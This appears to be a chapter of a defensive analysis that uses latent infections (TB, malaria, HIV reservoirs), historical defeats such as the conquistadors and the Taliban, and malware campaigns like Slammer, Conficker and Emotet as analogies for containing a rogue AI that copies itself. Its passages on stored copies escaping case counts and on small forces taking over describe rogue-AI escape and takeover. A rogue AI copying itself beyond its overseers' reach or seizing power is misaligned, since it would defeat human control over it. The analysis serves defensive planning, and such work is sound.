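Health agencies long estimated that a quarter of the world's population, or about two billion people, had latent TB. The figure comes from skin and blood tests that detect an immune reaction to the bacterium, not live bacteria. Behr, Edelstein and Ramakrishnan (2019), in *Is Mycobacterium tuberculosis infection life long?*, argued that most people who test positive are no longer infected. They pointed out that the reaction can persist after treatment has cured the infection, and that most people who test positive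 don't develop TB even when their immune systems are suppressed.

In *Estimating the global burden of viable Mycobacterium tuberculosis infection*, Schwalb, Dodd and colleagues (2026) modelled how many people still carry live bacteria. They assumed that about 81% of infected people are free of them after one year, 92% after two years and 97% after ten. On that basis, they estimated that 289 million people carried live bacteria in 2022, including those ill with TB. That is 3.7% of the world's population, about a seventh of the older figure.

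The model also puts the true annual risk of infection at about three times what surveys had suggested, because surveys missed many past infections in people whose test results had returned to negative. More people therefore catch TB than researchers had thought, but most clear it. Nearly half of the 289 million had caught it within the previous two years, so this hidden population depends heavily on new infections.

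The total is uncertain because no available test can confirm that someone carries live bacteria. The clearance rates come from another model, and slower clearance would raise the total considerably. *Insights into protection against Mycobacterium tuberculosis infection* cites experiments in which non-human primates eliminated the bacteria completely, which is some direct evidence that clearance happens. The World Health Organization (WHO) now describes a quarter of the world's population as having been infected, rather than as currently infected, which fits the evidence better.

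Herpes estimates also rely on signs of an immune response. In *Herpes simplex virus*, James, Harfouche and colleagues (2020) pooled test results from many studies and adjusted for the tests' errors. But herpes infection lasts for life, so anyone who has ever had it still has it, whereas the number of people ever infected with TB can be very different from the number infected now.

### Dormant malaria parasites

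*Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria, enters the body through a mosquito bite and goes to the liver. Some of the parasites multiply there and move into the blood, where they cause fever. Others stay in the liver as single dormant cells for weeks or months before they multiply and enter the blood. Common malaria drugs such as chloroquine kill the parasites in the blood but not the dormant ones.

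Robinson, Wampfler and colleagues (2015) measured how often *vivax* infections come from parasites lying dormant in the liver. They gave 524 children in Papua New Guinea drugs that clear parasites from the blood, and gave some of them primaquine as well, which kills the dormant ones. Over the next eight months, primaquine cut the risk of *vivax* infection by about 80%. This suggests that, among children who didn't get primaquine, roughly four in five infections that looked new came from parasites already in their livers.

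No standard test can find the dormant parasites, so to eliminate them, health workers would have to treat many people who have none. Treatment with primaquine can destroy red blood cells in people with a common inherited enzyme deficiency.

### Worn-out T cells

T cells can also recognise a pathogen and still fail to clear it. The classic evidence comes from two closely related strains of LCMV, a virus that infects mice. Mice clear one strain within about two weeks. The other multiplies faster and in more tissues, and it persists for months. The killer T cells that recognise it multiply at first, but after weeks of constant stimulation they gradually stop killing infected cells. Immunologists call this exhaustion, and it also occurs in people with HIV or chronic hepatitis.

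Exhausted T cells carry large amounts of PD-1, a receptor that restrains them. When Barber, Wherry and colleagues (2006) blocked the signal through PD-1 in mice with the persistent strain, the T cells recovered some of their function and the amount of virus fell. But mice born without the molecule that triggers PD-1 died within days of infection because their T cells did so much damage. Exhaustion may therefore partly protect the body from its own T cells.

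### The HIV reservoir

HIV mostly infects helper T cells and inserts its genes into their DNA. Most infected cells soon die, but a few survive as resting memory cells in which the viral genes are silent. These cells are the main reason drugs cannot cure HIV, although the virus also evades antibodies by mutating and exhausts killer T cells. *HIV-1 Latency* estimates that about one in a million resting helper T cells is latently infected, or fewer than ten million cells in a patient.

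Antiretroviral drugs stop HIV from infecting new cells and can reduce the virus in the blood to undetectable levels. They don't remove cells that are already infected. If no new cells join the reservoir, though, it might eventually die out. Finzi, Blankson and colleagues (1999), in *Latent infection of CD4+ T cells provides a mechanism for lifelong persistence*, measured the reservoir in 34 treated adults and found that it halved about every 44 months. Siliciano, Kajdas and colleagues (2003), in *Long-term follow-up studies confirm the stability of the latent reservoir for HIV-1*, found the same half-life in people treated for up to seven years. For a reservoir of a million cells to fall to one takes

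log₂(1,000,000) × 44 months ≈ 19.9 × 44 months ≈ 73 years

The reservoir's starting size makes little difference. A reservoir of 100,000 cells would still take about 61 years to clear, whereas doubling the half-life would double the time.

The half-life did not stay constant. McMyn, Varriale and colleagues (2023), in *The latent reservoir of inducible, infectious HIV-1 does not decrease*, studied 42 people who had been on treatment for an average of 22 years. If the reservoir had kept halving every 44 months, they would have had about 0.02 detectable infected cells per million resting helper T cells. They had 0.62, slightly more than the 0.54 found in people treated for less than seven years. In the best-fitting model, the reservoir doubled every 23 years after the seventh year of treatment, though the data are also consistent with no change. A second test, which counts intact copies of the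 virus's genes whether or not they can be activated, suggested a slow decline, with a half-life of nine years.

The comparison is mostly between different people, because only four of the 42 were also measured early in treatment. Still, both tests rule out a steady 44-month half-life. If the decline stops after seven years, a reservoir of a million cells levels off at about 270,000, so even the estimate of 73 years is too optimistic.

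The reservoir lasts because infected cells divide, and each dividing cell copies the viral genes with the rest of its DNA. In McMyn and colleagues' samples, about 80% of the viruses that grew in the laboratory shared the sequence of a key gene with another virus from the same person, which suggests that most came from copied cells. *Why the HIV Reservoir Never Runs Dry* reports that viruses recovered from treated patients generally lacked mutations for resistance to the patients' drugs. If HIV had still been spreading from cell to cell during treatment, such mutations should have become common.

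Individual memory T cells are short-lived. *Extensive proteomic and transcriptomic changes quench the TCR/CD3 activation signal* calculates that a million of them with a half-life of 50 days would be gone in less than three years if they did not divide. For the HIV reservoir to have a half-life of 44 months, division has to replace about 96% of the cells that die. If it replaces all of them, the reservoir never shrinks. Memory T cells divide because the body needs to remember past infections for decades, and the same division allows HIV to persist.

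The HIV reservoir can shrink much faster in children treated from early infancy. Vela, Carrere and colleagues (2024), in *Profound reduction of HIV-1 reservoir cells over 3 decades of antiretroviral therapy*, followed twins who started treatment at ten weeks old. Over 28 years, intact copies of the virus became 4,000 to 13,000 times rarer. Halving every 44 months would have made them only about 200 times rarer. But in 49 Thai children who started treatment before 21 weeks of age, most measures of the reservoir fell quickly for just over a year and then levelled off, according to *Rapid and profound decay of inducible and intact HIV genomes*.

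### When HIV treatment stops

About 41 million people were living with HIV at the end of 2025, and 78% of them were receiving antiretroviral drugs, according to DZIF's *World AIDS Day 2026* (2026). If they stop taking the drugs, the virus normally returns within weeks, because a single dormant infected cell can reactivate and restart the infection. Hill and colleagues (2014) estimated with a mathematical model that the reservoir of these cells would have to shrink about 2,000-fold for most patients to go a year without a rebound, and more than 10,000-fold to prevent one altogether.

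Thirteen people are known to have reached sustained remission from HIV after a stem cell transplant, according to KCUR's *This Kansas City man is helping advance HIV research* (2026). All of them needed the transplant for another serious disease, usually a blood cancer. The transplant replaces the patient's immune system with the donor's, and most of the donors had two copies of a mutation that disables CCR5, a protein that most HIV uses to enter cells. In some recent cases the donor had one copy or none, according to Live Science's *'Oslo patient' likely cured of HIV after getting stem cell transplant*, so resistant cells are not always necessary. Destroying most of the old immune system may matter just as much.

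Doctors announced two of the thirteen cases in July 2026. One of the two patients also had hepatitis B, which the HIV drugs had been suppressing. When the patient stopped the drugs, HIV stayed undetectable for a year but hepatitis B returned within 25 days, according to Tribuna do Planalto's *Dois novos casos de remissão do HIV são anunciados*.

No test can check every part of the body for surviving HIV, so doctors often speak of remission rather than cure. Earlier cases explain their caution. Two men in Boston had no detectable HIV after transplants from donors without the mutation, but the virus returned 12 weeks after one stopped treatment and 32 weeks after the other did. A child in Mississippi, treated from about 30 hours after birth, went 27 months without drugs before the virus came back.

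Transplants are too dangerous for people who don't otherwise need one, so researchers are also trying to help the immune system control HIV without eliminating it. In a trial with no control group, ten people in San Francisco received a series of experimental immune treatments and then stopped their HIV drugs. Seven controlled the virus for a time, one of them for more than 18 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At San Francisco General, researchers are learning how to control HIV* (2026). In another trial, of genetically modified T cells, two of the three patients given a standard dose kept HIV at very low or undetectable levels without drugs, one for over two years, according to Reuters' *Small study shows one-time cell therapy can control HIV infection* (2026).

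In recent studies of patients given antibodies that work against many strains of HIV, the size of the reservoir did not predict who would stay in remission, according to aidsmap's *'We finally understand what we have to do'* (2026). A patient whose immune system can stop a few reactivated cells from spreading the virus may be able to live with a large reservoir. The virus is then suppressed but not eliminated, and it stays suppressed only as long as the immune response lasts.

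### When immunity weakens

HIV attacks the immune system itself by infecting helper T cells, which B cells and killer T cells depend on to fight the virus. Helper T cells also multiply in response to HIV, which gives it more cells to infect. Douek and colleagues (2002) found that HIV preferentially infects the helper T cells that recognise it. Without treatment, the total number of helper T cells usually falls over several years until the body can no longer control other infections.

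Some of those infections have been in the body for years. In TB, helper T cells release signals that keep the macrophages in a granuloma active. As HIV depletes these T cells, the granuloma can break down, and the bacteria multiply and spread. The WHO estimated in 2023 that people with HIV were about 16 times as likely as other people to fall ill with TB. That figure includes illness from both new and old infections.

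Selwyn and colleagues (1989) studied drug users at a clinic in New York. Among those who had HIV and had previously tested positive for TB, about 8% a year became ill with it, while nobody without HIV did during the study. The usual estimate for people without HIV who test positive is 5–10% over a lifetime. Before HIV weakened their immune systems, those who later became ill would have looked just like people who had cleared TB.

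### What case counts miss

In the population model, dormant members waking from a reservoir are an influx that continues even after defenders stop every new arrival from outside. Suppose one reservoir has 100 dormant members, of which 10% wake each week, and another has 1,000, of which 1% wake each week. At first, both add ten active members a week, so if defenders remove active members at the same rate in each case, the number of active members will be the same even though one reservoir is ten times larger. If nothing is added to either reservoir, the first will be almost empty after a year, but the second will still have about 600 members.

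A count of active cases therefore doesn't measure how many are hidden. The count can fall to zero while the reservoir stays the same size, as happens in a patient whose HIV drugs are working. Researchers have to look for the hidden pathogens directly, as McMyn and colleagues did, or clear them from one group of people and compare that group with another, as in the malaria trial. A count of the running copies of a rogue AI would likewise miss stored copies, which a later section covers.

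### Why smallpox and rinderpest could be eliminated

People have eradicated only two infectious diseases. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. Rinderpest, a disease of cattle and related animals, was last seen in 2001, and international agencies declared it eradicated in 2011.

Neither smallpox nor rinderpest had a reservoir in the body like that of herpes or HIV. People and animals that survived infection cleared the virus and were immune afterwards. Smallpox infected only humans. Rinderpest also infected wild animals such as buffalo, but it could not survive in them for long without cattle, so vaccinating cattle was enough to eradicate it. Both diseases had effective vaccines, and neither virus changed its surface enough to escape them.

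Most cases were also easy to see. Smallpox caused a distinctive rash, and people were rarely infectious before they had symptoms. Health workers could therefore find a patient, vaccinate the people nearby and stop the outbreak without vaccinating everyone. Rinderpest usually caused severe illness, although mild strains made it harder to find in East Africa, where it survived longest.

Chickenpox shows how much a single missing condition matters. It has an effective vaccine, a visible rash and no animal host, but the virus stays latent in nerve cells and can return decades later as shingles. An older person with shingles can give chickenpox to a child who has never had it. Even if every case of chickenpox stopped today, vaccination would have to continue until the last carrier died.

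Most polio cases are not visible, since only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. Health workers partly make up for this by testing sewage for the virus, and they have eliminated two of its three wild types. Measles meets all the conditions that smallpox did but still kills around 100,000 people a year. It is so contagious that about 95% of people need to be immune to stop it spreading.

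## When have outnumbered attackers won?

The states and species that still exist are mostly those whose defences held, so their record makes defence look more reliable than it is. Suppose 1,000 societies each face a hostile group. Half have strong defences, with a 1% chance of collapse per decade, and half have weak ones, with a 20% chance. The average risk at the start is 10.5% per decade. After a century, about 452 of the strong societies remain but only 54 of the weak ones, and the average risk among the survivors is 3%. A historian who studied only the survivors would underestimate the original risk by a factor of more than three.

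Real losses have been common too. According to Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007), 66 of 207 states ceased to exist between 1816 and 2000, though other states ended most of the 66. Biologists think that more than 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct, but fossils rarely show whether disease was the cause. The most useful evidence therefore comes from recent defeats.

### Frogs, chestnuts and devils

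The chytrid fungus grows in the skin of amphibians and disrupts the salts in their blood until their hearts stop. It probably came from Asia, and human trade helped it spread. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, linked chytrid disease to declines in at least 501 species. They classed 90 of these as extinct or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had declined by more than 90%. Of 292 surviving species with known trends, only 60 showed signs of recovery, mostly small increases in individual populations.

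Most of this evidence is retrospective, because the declines peaked in the 1980s and scientists discovered the fungus only in 1998. When Lambert and Womack (2020) tried to reproduce the strength-of-evidence grades from the published data table, more than half of the grades changed, many dropping to expert opinion alone. They accepted that chytrid had harmed amphibians but not that the data implicated it in most of the 501 declines. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) replied in *Response to Comment* that their critics had relied on four columns of the table, whereas the original grades drew on 454 references and on specialists' knowledge. Both sides may be right, since a specialist's judgement can be sound even if outsiders can't reproduce it.

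A separate assessment suggests that 90 extinctions is plausible. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues, 2023) counted 37 documented amphibian extinctions from all causes and 185 more species that are possibly extinct. Disease was the main reason for 79% of moves into the "possibly extinct" group between 1980 and 2004, and for 89% since. The group grew by 161 species over the whole period, so disease would account for roughly 130. However, several of the same specialists worked on both assessments, and some missing species may be found again. *Simultaneous Detection of Missing Amphibians and Their Fungal Pathogen* reports DNA traces of a Brazilian frog that had been missing for over 40 years.

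Museum specimens provide better evidence of cause at one site. Boyette, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Detection Lag in a Cryptic Panzootic*, tested 327 preserved frogs from a Brazilian research station where several species had crashed around 1979. They found no chytrid in frogs collected before the crash and widespread infection in those collected just after it. Nobody collected frogs there between 1978 and 1982, so the specimens cannot show exactly when the fungus arrived.

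The chytrid fungus can wipe out a species because it also lives on amphibians that tolerate it. By 2009 it had killed off Tanzania's Kihansi spray toad in the wild, although zoos kept the species alive. According to *Monitoring the Prevalence and Distribution of Chytrid Fungus*, conservationists released 1,000 captive-bred toads in February 2022 and 98% died. A survey that December found the fungus in four of the seven amphibian species sampled there. The fungus had clearly outlasted the wild population it destroyed, although the survey doesn't by itself show what killed the released toads.

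Chestnut blight, another fungus from Asia, had killed about 4.2 billion American chestnut stems by the 1950s, according to *Optimizing genomic selection for blight resistance in American chestnut backcross populations*. *Comparative Genomics Analyses of Lifestyle Transitions* describes it as only a weak pathogen on the Chinese and Japanese chestnuts it evolved with. It kills American trees by blocking the flow of water and nutrients under the bark, but it does not infect the roots, so new shoots keep growing. About 431 million stems survive as seedlings and sprouts. They almost never produce viable seed before the blight reaches them again, so a count of living stems greatly overstates how well the species is doing.

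*Commodity risk assessment of Quercus petraea plants from the UK* reports that the blight fungus can also live on oaks, where it usually causes only superficial damage. Waiting for it to run out of chestnuts would therefore not work. A virus that weakens the fungus now keeps the disease in check in much of Europe, but *A threshold level of oxalate oxidase transgene expression reduces Cryphonectria parasitica-induced necrosis* reports that the virus has had only limited success in the United States. American breeders have instead crossed surviving trees with Chinese chestnuts. *Genomic approaches to accelerate American chestnut restoration* (2026) found that trees with an average of 70–85% American ancestry could become significantly more resistant.

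Researchers first noticed a contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils in 1996. When one devil bites another, living tumour cells pass between them and grow in the new animal, which usually dies within two years. The devil's immune system should reject these cells as foreign, but Hannah Siddle and colleagues reported in 2013 that the cells display few MHC molecules, so T cells have little to detect. Calum Cunningham and colleagues (2021) estimated that the devil population fell from about 53,000 in 1996 to 16,900 in 2020. Some devils have recovered from tumours. In 2020 Austin Patton and colleagues estimated that each infected devil now infects only about one other, but Maximilian Stammnitz and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could not reproduce this result.

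The frogs, chestnuts and devils all faced a pathogen their ancestors had never encountered. The two fungi can also survive without the host they are killing. The devil cancer lives only in devils and would die out with them, but it can keep spreading when few devils are left.

### When killing the host is a disadvantage

Most pathogens need living hosts, and this limits the damage they can do. In a standard model of epidemics, each infected animal infects on average

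R = βS/(α + c)

others. S is the number of animals that can still catch the disease, β measures how easily it spreads, α is the rate at which it kills infected animals, and c is the rate at which infections end for other reasons, such as recovery. As the disease kills hosts, S falls. Once R drops below 1, the epidemic fades out with some hosts still alive.

Devils lack much of this protection because they bite each other when they mate and fight over food. A devil in a sparse population may still get about as many bites as one in a crowded population, so R hardly depends on S. Rare frogs lack it because they keep catching chytrid from other species. In the population model for rogue AIs, this corresponds to an influx that does not fall as the victims disappear.

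Natural selection can also favour less deadly strains. In the standard account, which Roy Anderson and Robert May developed around 1980, a strain that multiplies faster inside its host is usually easier to catch but kills the host sooner. Suppose a strain's transmission rate rises with the square root of the rate at which it kills. The strain that spreads best then kills hosts at the same rate as infections end for other reasons, so half of infected hosts die of the disease. If infections end for other reasons at 5% a day, the best-spreading strain also kills at 5% a day. A strain that kills at 20% a day is twice as easy to catch, but its hosts are infectious for an average of four days instead of ten, so each infects 20% fewer animals.

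The classic test began in Australia in 1950, when government scientists released the myxoma virus, which is mild in its South American hosts, to kill European rabbits. Frank Fenner and colleagues then collected virus from the wild for three decades and tested it on laboratory rabbits with no inherited resistance, so that evolution in the rabbits would not hide evolution in the virus. The table groups the samples by the share of laboratory rabbits they killed.

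| Years | Killed over 95% | Killed 70–95% | Killed under 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–51 | 100% of samples | 0% | 0% |
| 1952–55 | 33% | 53% | 13% |
| 1955–58 | 6% | 55% | 40% |
| 1975–81 | 5% | 67% | 28% |

Mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on a rabbit's skin. The original strain killed over 99% of infected rabbits, typically in less than two weeks, while the strains that replaced it left rabbits alive and infectious for longer. The mildest strains also spread less well, because they left less virus in the skin for mosquitoes to carry.

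The new strains were still very deadly, and they became common only after the virus had killed most of Australia's rabbits. The rabbits also evolved resistance. A strain that killed about 90% of previously unexposed wild rabbits killed only about 25% of those whose ancestors had been through seven epidemics. The virus adapted in turn. Peter Kerr and colleagues reported in 2017 that some viruses from the 1990s caused an immune collapse in laboratory rabbits and were again extremely lethal to them.

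Selection for restraint fails when a parasite loses little by killing its host. Anthrax spores, for example, survive for years in the soil around a carcass. It can also fail when several strains compete inside one animal, because the fastest-growing strain may win even if it spreads less well between animals. Fast and deadly strains can also do well early in an epidemic, when new hosts are plentiful. A later section covers whether rogue AIs would need humans enough to be restrained in this way.

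### States that lost

Terrorist groups rarely get what they want. Of all the groups Jones and Libicki counted, including those still active, 4% had won by 2006. Max Abrahms found in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) that 28 groups had achieved 7% of their 42 policy objectives.

Insurgents do much better. Ben Connable and Martin Libicki's *How Insurgencies End* (2010) studied 89 insurgencies. Governments had won 28 and insurgents 26, while 19 had mixed outcomes and 16 were unfinished. Insurgents won 36% of the conflicts that had ended. Selection inflates this figure, because a rebellion that police crush in its first month never becomes an insurgency. The figure still suggests that a state's chances get much worse once a group is large enough to fight a war.

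The Taliban lost power in Afghanistan in 2001 and took it back in 2021. On paper, the government had about 300,000 soldiers and police against perhaps 75,000 Taliban fighters, but its former finance minister, Khalid Payenda, later said that most of the 300,000 did not exist. Corrupt commanders had invented many of them to collect their pay.

The Afghan soldiers who did exist depended on American air support and on foreign contractors who maintained their aircraft. The United States agreed in February 2020 to leave, and its watchdog for Afghan reconstruction later judged the withdrawal the most important reason for the army's collapse. The Taliban also had a long-standing refuge in Pakistan. Many Afghan commanders negotiated surrenders instead of fighting, and each surrender made it less likely that the next garrison would get help. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August 2021 and Kabul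 on 15 August. The defence had held the Taliban back for twenty years, which gave little indication of how quickly it could fail.

In Port-au-Prince, gangs have defeated the Haitian state without replacing it. Rival gangs joined forces in early 2024, closed the airport, freed thousands of prisoners and forced the prime minister, Ariel Henry, to resign. UN officials told the Security Council in July 2025 that gangs controlled about 90% of the capital. That September, the Council approved a new international force of about 5,500 to fight them. Estimates put gang membership at around 12,000, a tiny fraction of the city's roughly three million people but more than the available police. Smugglers brought in guns, mostly from the United States, and Haitian politicians and businesspeople had paid gangs for years.

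These gangs live partly off extortion, so they need residents who can pay. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a bandit who controls a place securely has reason to keep its people productive, while one who may soon be driven out gains more by taking everything at once. This reasoning resembles virulence theory, and in both cases competition weakens the reason for restraint. When gangs fight over a neighbourhood, a rival may collect whatever one of them leaves behind.

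### The conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used European conquests to challenge the idea that a group needs more power than everyone else combined to take over the world. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, all with small European forces. Kokotajlo attributed their success largely to better technology and strategy. He cautioned that he was not a historian and that the cases proved nothing about AI.

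According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000–200,000 native allies for the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, against 80,000–300,000 Aztec warriors. By these figures, Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the attackers, and the two armies may have been similar in size. Many of the allies, such as the Tlaxcalans, were enemies of the Aztecs and fought for their own reasons. Cortés needed their numbers, and they did not expect to end up under Spanish rule, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them and ruled the whole region.

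Critics of the argument also pointed to disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor and many of his soldiers. It also killed Cortés's allies, but most Spaniards had caught it in childhood and were immune. Pizarro arrived in Peru just after a civil war, which an epidemic may have helped to start by killing the previous ruler. Kokotajlo accepted that this kind of disarray was probably necessary but thought it common enough that his conclusion changed little. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read more history and that his overall opinion had not changed.

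Afonso took Malacca in 1511 with about 1,200 men. Disease does not explain his victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same infections as Europeans. But he was capturing ports that his ships could reach rather than ruling large populations inland, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

The selection problem here makes attackers look more successful than they were, because people mostly remember the conquistadors who won. An estimate of how often such expeditions succeed would also have to include failures like that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

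### Where numbers did not decide

| Attacker | New to the defender? | Did defenders switch sides or give up? | Outside support | Could it do without the defender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chytrid fungus | Yes | – | Other amphibians | Yes |
| Chestnut blight | Yes | – | Other trees | Yes |
| Devil cancer | Yes | – | None | No |
| Taliban | No | Yes | Refuge in Pakistan | No |
| Port-au-Prince gangs | No | Partly | Smuggled guns | No |
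| Cortés | Yes | Yes, among Aztec subjects | Native allies, ships from Spanish colonies | No |

Defenders' numbers matter less against a novel attacker, because defenders who cannot recognise or resist it do nothing to remove it. A collapse of loyalty can do more damage, since a defender who changes sides weakens one army and strengthens the other. When attackers have outside support, counting only those on the battlefield understates their strength. An attacker that does not need the defenders has no reason to stop, but most of the human attackers in these cases won while still needing people to tax, rob or rule.

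These conditions make defeat more likely but not certain. At the Brazilian research station, chytrid was new to the site and could spread between frog species. Of the 27 species with recorded outcomes, five vanished and six declined drastically, but 16 reportedly kept stable numbers.

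## What has fighting self-copying software shown?

Malware is the closest existing parallel to a rogue AI that copies itself. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone's help. A botnet is a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely. Police and engineers have fought both for decades, sometimes with methods borrowed from immunology.

### A worm too fast for people to stop

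On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. David Moore and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had taken about 37 minutes to double. Slammer was faster because it fitted into a single packet of data, which an infected computer could send without waiting for a reply.

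At the initial pace, one infected computer would have led to 75,000 in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds, although the worm slowed as it clogged its own connections. In the population model, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds means a replication rate of about 0.08 per second. To stop the growth, defenders would have had to clean each infected computer within about 12 seconds on average, which is too little time for anyone to notice a new worm, work out how it spreads and respond.

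Network operators blocked Slammer's traffic within hours, which was easy because all of it used one channel that few outsiders needed. By then the worm had disrupted cash machines and airline flights, though it contained no code to damage anything. Only a defence in place before the worm spread could have prevented this. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

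### Conficker: disarmed but not removed

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw it used. The internet research group CAIDA reported that as many as 114,911 computers scanned for victims in a single hour on the worm's first day. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched in January 2009.

Every day, infected computers generated a list of 250 website names and tried to contact them for new instructions. Defenders had to block every name, because the worm's author could take command by registering just one. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that register website names formed the Conficker Working Group to block them. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US government based on interviews with 15 members, describes the group's work.

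The author exploited a few errors by the group to update nearly a million computers to a version that generated 50,000 names a day. The group had less than three weeks to arrange with more than 100 countries to block them. Each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so the author could reach about 1% of the computers that day through one name the group missed, and would need about 69 missed names to reach half. However, the new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to one another, which blocking names could not prevent.

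Members considered keeping the author from controlling the botnet their biggest success. Its worst known use was selling fake antivirus software, which almost a million people bought. But the publicity may have scared the author off, or the author may never have planned anything worse, so it is hard to say how much harm the group prevented.

The members' biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million were infected. The range is wide because researchers can count only internet addresses, and a computer's address can change. German providers typically changed a customer's address every day, while Dutch customers could keep one for months, so counting addresses over a week would exaggerate infections in Germany.

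*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) corrected for this and followed the botnet in 62 countries for almost six years. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a median of 37% a year. Nearly a million computers were still infected after six years, even though the attackers had abandoned the botnet and weren't resisting the clean-up. At 37% a year, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

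Several governments had set up national centres that helped internet providers to notify customers with infected computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries, though there were too few such countries to rule out a modest effect. Providers may have decided that a botnet without a controller was not worth the expense. If so, they overlooked that the old infection was a sign that other attackers could enter the computer too. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records (6% when the researchers compared the records day by day).

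The working group reduced the harm from each Conficker infection but did little to reduce the number of infections, which in disease terms is tolerance rather than resistance. This worked because Conficker needed instructions from its creator. A rogue AI acts on its own goals, so cutting it off from its creator would not make it harmless.

Blocking also has to continue for as long as the infections last. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye and its partners registered the domain names that another botnet, Srizbi, would use to find its controllers. FireEye could not afford to keep registering them, and after about two weeks the criminals regained control.

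### Emotet: removed but rebuilt

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank logins, and its operators later used it to install other criminals' malware, including ransomware. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police from eight countries seized control of its hundreds of servers. Infected computers then contacted the police instead of the criminals, and in April an update written by German police deleted Emotet from those computers.

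This operation went further than the one against Conficker because it removed the infections themselves. But Emotet returned in November, less than ten months after the takedown. Another botnet, TrickBot, was installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. By March 2022 the telecommunications company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected computers in 179 countries.

Like LockBit, Emotet survived because police had not caught everyone who could rebuild it. Deleting all the running copies was not enough, because someone still had the code and could quickly spread it again through its partners' botnet.

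### The worm that removed another worm

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through another Windows flaw. A week later someone released Welchia, a worm that entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

Welchia overloaded networks by searching for new computers to infect. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and, for several hours in September, shut down the US State Department's system for screening visa applicants. It also infected cash machines at two banks. Owners could not test the patch or choose when to restart their computers.

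Much of this harm came from spreading, so better repair code would not have prevented it. A counter-worm that searched for computers more slowly would cause less disruption, but it would reach fewer of them before the hostile worm did. The German police avoided this problem with Emotet because infected computers were already contacting servers the police controlled. Defenders will not always have such a connection, which matters for RAND's proposal to use software against rogue AIs, discussed in a later section.

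Ordinary vaccination is safer but slower. Organisations kept finding Conficker on computers they had already cleaned, so the Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, built a tool that made a computer immune to three versions of the worm. The tool protected only computers whose owners installed it.

### Detecting intruders by negative selection

Antivirus programs traditionally look for signatures, meaning pieces of code from known malware, and so miss anything new. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Stephanie Forrest, Alan Perelson and colleagues proposed a method based on how the thymus removes T cells that react to the body. It is called negative selection and has four steps:

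1. Record normal data or behaviour as a set of short strings, called "self".
2. Generate random strings to serve as detectors.
3. Discard every detector that matches any string in self.
4. Compare new activity with the remaining detectors, and raise an alarm at any match.

Two strings match if they agree in enough adjacent positions. For example, 10110100 and 00110011 agree in positions two to five, so they match if the rule requires four in a row.

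Let p be the chance that a random detector matches a given string, S the number of strings in self, and f the acceptable chance of missing an abnormal string. As in de Boer and Perelson's model of immune receptors, the system needs −ln(f)/p working detectors, and to end up with that many it has to generate

N = −ln(f) / (p(1 − p)^S)

Suppose p is 1% and the system may miss 10% of abnormal strings. It then needs about 230 working detectors, however large self is, but the number it must generate to get them rises steeply:

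| Strings in self | Share of detectors that survive | Detectors to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 630 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 35,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | 5.3 million |
| 2,000 | 0.00000019% | 124 billion |

Each extra string in self eliminates another 1% of the detectors that have survived so far, so the number the system must generate grows exponentially. More specific detectors keep that number down. With 2,000 strings in self and p reduced to 0.05%, the system has to generate only about 12,500 detectors. But it must keep and run 4,600 of them, 20 times as many as before, because each one recognises fewer strings.

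Some intrusions also resemble normal activity so closely that any detector able to catch them would flag normal activity too. And normal activity on a computer changes far more than the proteins in a human body do. It changes whenever someone installs a program or an update, so a detector that raised no false alarms last week can raise one today.

One advantage is that every computer can have its own random detectors. If five computers each miss 10% of intrusions independently, all five will miss only one in 100,000. This helps only if a computer that detects an intrusion can warn or protect the others.

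### What became of computer immunology

Forrest's group built and tested several systems in the following years. According to Schrom and colleagues, one from 1996 learned how programs normally behaved and reacted to unfamiliar patterns. Another, from 2000, used a second signal, an idea borrowed from T cells, to reduce harmful false alarms. It slowed suspicious programs instead of stopping them at once, so a brief mistake did little damage. Schrom and colleagues call these systems success stories but add that they are decades old. Security software now commonly detects unusual behaviour, though mostly with statistical methods and machine learning rather than negative selection.

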